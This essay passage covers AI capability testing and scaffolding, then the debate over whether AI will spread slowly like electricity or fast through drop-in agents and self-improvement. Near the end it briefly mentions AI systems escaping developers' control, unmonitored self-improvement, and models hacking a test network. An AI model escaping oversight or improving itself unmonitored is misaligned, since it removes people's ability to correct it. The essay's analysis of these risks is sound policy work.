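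These shortfalls can multiply. If a test falls short in nine ways and each leaves 90 percent of the model's ability intact, the result reflects only 39 percent of that ability. Gringras and Salahshoor give a worked example in which the shortfalls leave 12 percent, but warn that it treats the shortfalls as independent and mixes some of them with differences between models. They also did not rerun the studies, so they can't tell how many conclusions would change with a better model. They propose a 13-item checklist for authors and journals that includes the model's version and settings. It would let readers see what a test covered, but it wouldn't make the test stronger.

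### Cost, stopping and the size of the margin

Elicitation takes a lot of time. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for just two of the models in its time-horizon work and did less for the others. For this reason, METR treats its published figures as lower bounds. UK AISI's quick automated tests take one or two weeks, including checks and reporting, while its most thorough tests take several weeks. Companies often give outside testers little time before a release.

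The usual approach, which OpenAI and UK AISI both follow, is to run cheap tests on every model and save thorough ones for models that do surprisingly well. But a cheap test is likely to use a weak scaffold, so it can miss models that need a closer look. If a company ran thorough tests only on models that scored above 45 percent on SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 33 percent would not have triggered one. Cheap tests save money safely only if the trigger is set very low, and then more models need the thorough test. UK AISI lists the reliability of its quick tests as an open question.

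Critics can also object that elicitation has no natural end, since there is always another scaffold to try. One answer is to stop when the gains become small. If successive weeks of work raise a score from 33 to 48, 57, 61 and 62 percent, another week probably won't add much, though a new idea can still start the score rising again. A better rule is to base the stopping point on the attacker's budget. A tester worried about small criminal groups can stop after matching the money and skill that such a group would have. This rule is little help against a state, which can keep going for years.

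The objection that a margin is a guess is harder to answer. A margin wide enough to cover the largest gaps, near 30 points, would put many harmless models under heavy restrictions, while one that suits Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench would be close to zero. Testers could remove some of the guesswork by rerunning the previous year's models in the best current scaffolds each year and publishing how much the scores had risen. After a few rounds they would know the usual size of the gain and how often it is much larger. This would work better for hacking than for biology, where the most realistic tests would themselves be dangerous to run.

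Models with published weights need the largest safety margin. If a company retests a model that runs on its own servers and gets a worrying result, it can restrict access the same day. Once the weights are published, a retest comes too late to change the release, though it can still show defenders which attacks to expect. Testers therefore also have to do their fine-tuning before publication, as OpenAI has promised to do.

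## Will AI spread as slowly as electricity?

The fullest case that AI's effects will come slowly is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They call this their median outcome but give no probabilities. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects will depend on the same slow human processes as those of earlier technologies.

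In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's effects would be gradual even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly. Neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should therefore change anyone's mind about their view. Their position is close to the strong form of the complements argument, applied to the whole economy.

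The economist Paul Krugman thinks electricity is a good precedent for AI, but he would give equal weight to the productivity boom after the Second World War, which came without any radical new technology, and the computer boom of the 1990s and 2000s, which faded disappointingly early. If AI turns out to resemble office computers more than electric motors, its productivity boom could be short even after a long wait.

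### Four stages with different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to an economic effect into four stages. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference give an example of each stage, a way to measure it and what slows it down.

| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
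| Products | AI code editor | Trials with and without the product | Unreliability, the last steps to real use |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms |

A model can improve quickly in the top row and change little in the bottom row. Narayanan gives the example that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

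In this account, slow adoption also slows the models' improvement. Narayanan thinks AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn from use, as self-driving cars did over decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a critical reading of the essay, notes that each round of progress would then have to wait for wide deployment, and suggests that a superhuman programmer might need less feedback from outside. That seems likely for coding, where a failed test reveals a mistake within seconds, but less likely for medicine, where a treatment's results may take months to appear.

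### Adoption at human speed

According to Narayanan's slides, about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but people used it in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. If AI made each of those hours 25 percent more productive, labour productivity would rise by 0.125 to 0.875 percent. The usage figures are from 2025 or earlier, but later surveys of firms also found that most use was light.

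In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that "deployment is not diffusion". People who wanted the internet in the 1990s waited years for cheaper computers and faster connections, and learned what it was for in the meantime. An AI company can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability overnight, so those people have to keep deciding whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor say this makes adoption feel much faster but has probably sped it up only slightly, because habits, organisations and laws still have to change. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the problems this causes are obvious.

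One argument that AI will spread faster than electricity is that it needs much less new equipment. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) notes that many of the complementary investments, such as data, computing power and cloud services, are already in place. Many users get a new AI system through a website or as a new feature in an app they already have, whereas a factory owner in 1900 often had to buy a power plant as well as motors. But the same report predicts that AI's full benefits will take time, because firms also need new skills, processes and business models.

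Falling prices remove another cause of the factories' delay. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If an insurer pays $13 in model fees to process a claim and $20 for a clerk to check the result, a year later the fees are $1 and the total has fallen from $33 to $21. After another year the total is about $20.08. By then the model's price hardly matters, and the insurer's costs depend on whether it still needs the clerk. For a user who doesn't check the results, the whole cost falls 13-fold a year.

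Some obstacles that look like slow human habits are easy to remove. Narayanan and Kapoor count the rare use of ChatGPT's reasoning models as evidence of slow adoption. Use rose quickly once OpenAI began choosing the model automatically, which they count as a success for better products. Both interpretations fit their framework, but the episode also shows that one company's product change can sometimes change in days how people use AI, even when their habits hadn't changed in a year.

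### Reliability where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where errors do serious harm. According to Prospect magazine, they point to hospital trials of tools for predicting conditions such as sepsis, which often failed in real use, and to self-driving cars, which took longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road. Their guide cites a survey by the American Medical Association in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent a year earlier.

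In the keynote talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) distinguished two kinds of agent that succeed 70 percent of the time. One always succeeds on 70 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest, so a firm can safely give it the tasks it can do. The other fails at random on 30 percent of attempts at any task, so the firm has to check everything. Ordinary benchmarks give both agents the same score.

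Narayanan's team therefore measured whether agents were consistent, coped with small changes, knew when they had failed and avoided irreparable mistakes. They tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can combine only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work and running without supervision.

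The Swedish mammography software fits this rule, since it did a high-stakes job with little supervision but could do nothing else. The rule may not last. The measurements used two benchmarks and models available by mid-2026, and they don't show that reliability has to keep lagging behind. If developers rewarded it in training as heavily as accuracy, it might catch up quickly. Safety rules also slow down only the people who follow them, which matters a good deal for misuse.

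### A worker instead of a tool

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a good enough AI would make most of the redesign unnecessary. Companies have to build a lot around current models to get much value from them, but he expected later systems to work more like a remote employee, who gets a computer and an account, reads the company's documents, asks colleagues questions and finishes projects that take weeks. A company could bring in such a "drop-in" worker without changing its routines. He thought the economic effect could come as a fairly sudden jump, because most companies would still be fitting weaker models into their work when these workers arrived.

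Suppose an industry has 100 insurers and ten of them finish reorganising around AI each year. After three years, 30 have done so. If a drop-in AI worker then appears that the other 70 can put to work within a year, the industry finishes in year four instead of year ten.

A drop-in AI worker could spread faster than electricity did, because firms already have the complements that a new employee needs, such as job descriptions, managers, training materials and procedures for checking a beginner's work. Factories, by contrast, had to reorganize layouts designed for steam before they gained much from electric motors.

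Narayanan replies that no laboratory milestone will by itself transform the economy. Agents need to become more reliable, someone has to connect them to existing systems, and much professional knowledge is unwritten. Regulations also forbid some productive uses, often for good reasons. He expects people to remove these barriers gradually, over a couple of decades, even if models stop improving. Office routines also assume that employees make mistakes independently and can be held responsible for them. If an insurer uses 500 copies of the same AI agent, all of them may misread the same clause, and the insurer can't discipline them.

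He uses programming as his test case. Developers decide what to build, write the code and then deliver it, which includes testing it, maintaining it and taking responsibility for it. Writing the code was about a third of the work, so doing it instantly would raise output by at most half. But a drop-in worker would also do the other two thirds, so this limit applies only while people still do that work. In the GitHub data, agents that took on some of the later steps doubled the gain in releases.

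The blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can learn to do everything people can. If it can't yet do a job, theahura says, a company can pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings. This would probably work well for tasks with a recognisable right answer. The argument is less convincing for tasks that require judgement, because a recording of a manager turning down a project doesn't show whether the decision was right, and the company may not know for years.

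New firms can avoid much of the redesign by building around AI from the start, as some American start-ups have done, but they still have to win customers. If such firms hold 1 percent of a market and double their share every two years, they reach 16 percent after eight years and 64 percent after twelve. That would be much faster than the spread of electric motors, but it would still take more than a decade.

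### Scaffolds written by models

An AI model can write software that makes other models more useful, whereas an electric motor couldn't draw up plans for a new factory. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how well strong models could write such software, called a scaffold, for a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, which they didn't retrain. The tasks came from four benchmarks on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. In a typical question, the model must predict where a character will look for an object that somebody moved while the character was out of the room.

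Each builder model received 195 sample questions with answers. It wrote a scaffold, tried it on the samples, studied the errors and revised it, usually about five times. The researchers then scored the finished scaffold on the full set of 3,900 questions.

| Arrangement | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini with a plain prompt | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.4, a larger model, with a plain prompt | 61.9% |
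| GPT-5.4-mini with scaffolds it wrote itself | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, average of all 57 AI-written scaffolds | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with the best AI-written scaffold | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with a scaffold designed by people | 93.9% |

In the study, all 57 scaffolds improved on the plain prompt. On average, the small model outscored the larger model without a scaffold, even when the small model used scaffolds it had written itself. Better models wrote better scaffolds, and the same model wrote better ones when it had more time to reason. Scaffolds written by Anthropic's Opus 4.7 averaged 71.1 percent at its lowest reasoning setting and 85.6 percent at its highest.

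Much of the gain came from replacing the small model with ordinary programs, which the builders wrote after noticing regularities in the questions. In the best run, fixed code and rules answered 86 percent of the questions. In another, they answered every question and scored 87.9 percent without the small model. A strong model can still usefully pass on its abilities this way, but only for problems regular enough to turn into rules. The scaffolds did worst on questions about what one character thinks another believes about a third, and on guessing people's goals from their actions.

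The comparison also gives a scaffold to the smaller model but not to GPT-5.4, which might have improved with one too. When Qian and colleagues tried scaffolds on a stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, its average score rose from 76.1 to 87.1 percent. But almost all of that gain came from one benchmark, and scores fell in nine of the 20 combinations of builder and benchmark.

The study therefore supports only the claim that AI can build its own complements when they are software and it can quickly check whether they work. Salesforce's engineers got similar help with their failing tests, and OpenAI's Astra models made their own tools while breaking into a test network. An insurer reorganising its claims department rarely has 195 examples with correct answers to check against. If the reorganisation takes five years, two for software and three for retraining and approvals, AI that writes the software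 in a month shortens the wait to about three years.

### Risks that need little adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, which gives society many chances to intervene. This is less reassuring when the AI company itself is the user. Its staff can use a new model before outsiders can. They already have the code, the computers and the expertise, and they don't need to persuade customers or regulators.

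In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's main objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is that AI will enter a loop of improving itself. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which progress speeds up sharply once AI automates AI research. It expects the loop to begin within two to ten years, and thinks the resulting models will overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

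In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits lie outside the AI, so improving its design can't remove them. In his keynote, Narayanan gives the example of medical treatments, whose trials can last 10 to 15 years and involve thousands of people. He also notes that "self-improvement" can mean anything from automatically testing small model changes to replacing hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide. AI already does well on improvements that are easy to check, such as making a model faster, and he expects much slower progress on the rest.

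The example of medical trials is good evidence about cures but weak evidence about harm, because a system that escapes its developers' control or attacks a network doesn't have to pass a safety trial first. Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that people can keep control of AI without first giving it the right goals, and that doing so doesn't look especially hard. They acknowledge that a reader can accept their economics and reject that argument. They also concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, a qualification Narayanan repeated in July 2026.

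Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) sets out where the two camps agree. One camp still expected AI to transform the world within a decade, while the other expected gradual growth. But Kapoor and his co-authors agreed on the need to prevent unmonitored self-improvement, which suggests that neither camp relies on slow adoption as a safeguard inside AI companies.

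Misuse by individuals also needs little adoption. A fraudster doesn't have to retrain a department or ask for approval, and users like him benefit most from falling prices because they don't pay anyone to check the work. Attackers' use of ready-made hacking scaffolds rose markedly in about two months, but defenders are often large organisations that change as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor predict. If they are right about adoption, the gap between attackers and defenders will last longer, which makes their forecast worrying for security even though it is reassuring about jobs.

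### Whether slow use makes later change more abrupt

Unused capability may build up and then take effect all at once. Aschenbrenner's jump depends on this, since it is larger if firms have made little use of earlier models. Narayanan argues in his slides that trying to keep advanced AI in a few hands makes shocks more sudden when they come. He would rather promote wide use and build society's ability to cope.

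There is some case for wide access to AI in cybersecurity. Open-weight models have followed closed ones by four to seven months, so restricting the best model only delays attackers from getting something similar. Organisations that have had no access by then will have had no practice using it for defence. But wide access would also help attackers, who adapt faster. A delay of a few months is valuable mainly if defenders use it to install updates. Giving defenders access first, as OpenAI did with the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra, gives them some practice while still delaying attackers.

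In the wider economy, whether an overhang ends suddenly probably depends on whether everyone is missing the same complement. Suppose 1,000 firms can't use a capability until they deal with their own approvals and old software, which takes each firm between one and ten years. About 100 firms will start using it each year, and the overhang will shrink gradually. If all 1,000 are waiting for the same piece of software, they can all start the month it comes out.

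Some obstacles to adopting AI are shared by many employers, while others are local. OpenAI removed a shared obstacle when it began choosing the model for users automatically, and a reliable AI that could drop into an existing job would remove another. Bank liability rules, hospital records and staff training are mostly local obstacles, or at least differ between countries. Sudden change is therefore most likely to follow slow adoption in work done entirely on computers, such as programming and customer support, because one product can serve thousands of employers. It is least likely where each employer needs its own permission.

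### Observations that would settle it

Part of the normal-technology view is very hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor call their core claim, that effects depend on deployment, almost a tautology. They say 2027 will look much like 2025, and they decline to describe 2035. The testable part is their prediction that large effects will take decades.

They plan to turn the Holistic Agent Leaderboard into an early warning system for when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field, which would provide a useful test. They think agents must cross this threshold to have a large effect, but that crossing it is not always enough. Suppose agents cross it for bookkeeping in 2027. If output per bookkeeper has barely changed by 2032, except at firms that reorganised, that would support the slow view. If it jumps within a year, even at firms that changed nothing, that would support Aschenbrenner's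 view.

Signs that AI is reliable enough to work unsupervised would appear earlier. On the slow view, firms will keep people checking AI's work for many years. Insurers accepting liability for unsupervised general-purpose agents would be strong evidence against this, because insurers lose money when they misjudge reliability. So would an agent that connects itself to a hospital's or a bank's old systems in weeks, which now takes a team of people months or years. Evidence that agents can do this only in software companies would do little to weaken the slow view.

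Signs of self-improvement would be harder to interpret. If AI companies' research sped up several-fold while their staff and computing grew no faster than before, the AI Futures Project would have been right about the self-improvement loop. Narayanan would still expect the rest of the economy to take decades, and the evidence on that would be how quickly industries such as insurance and construction changed afterwards. The evidence on the risks would be how long defenders took to catch up after each new model.
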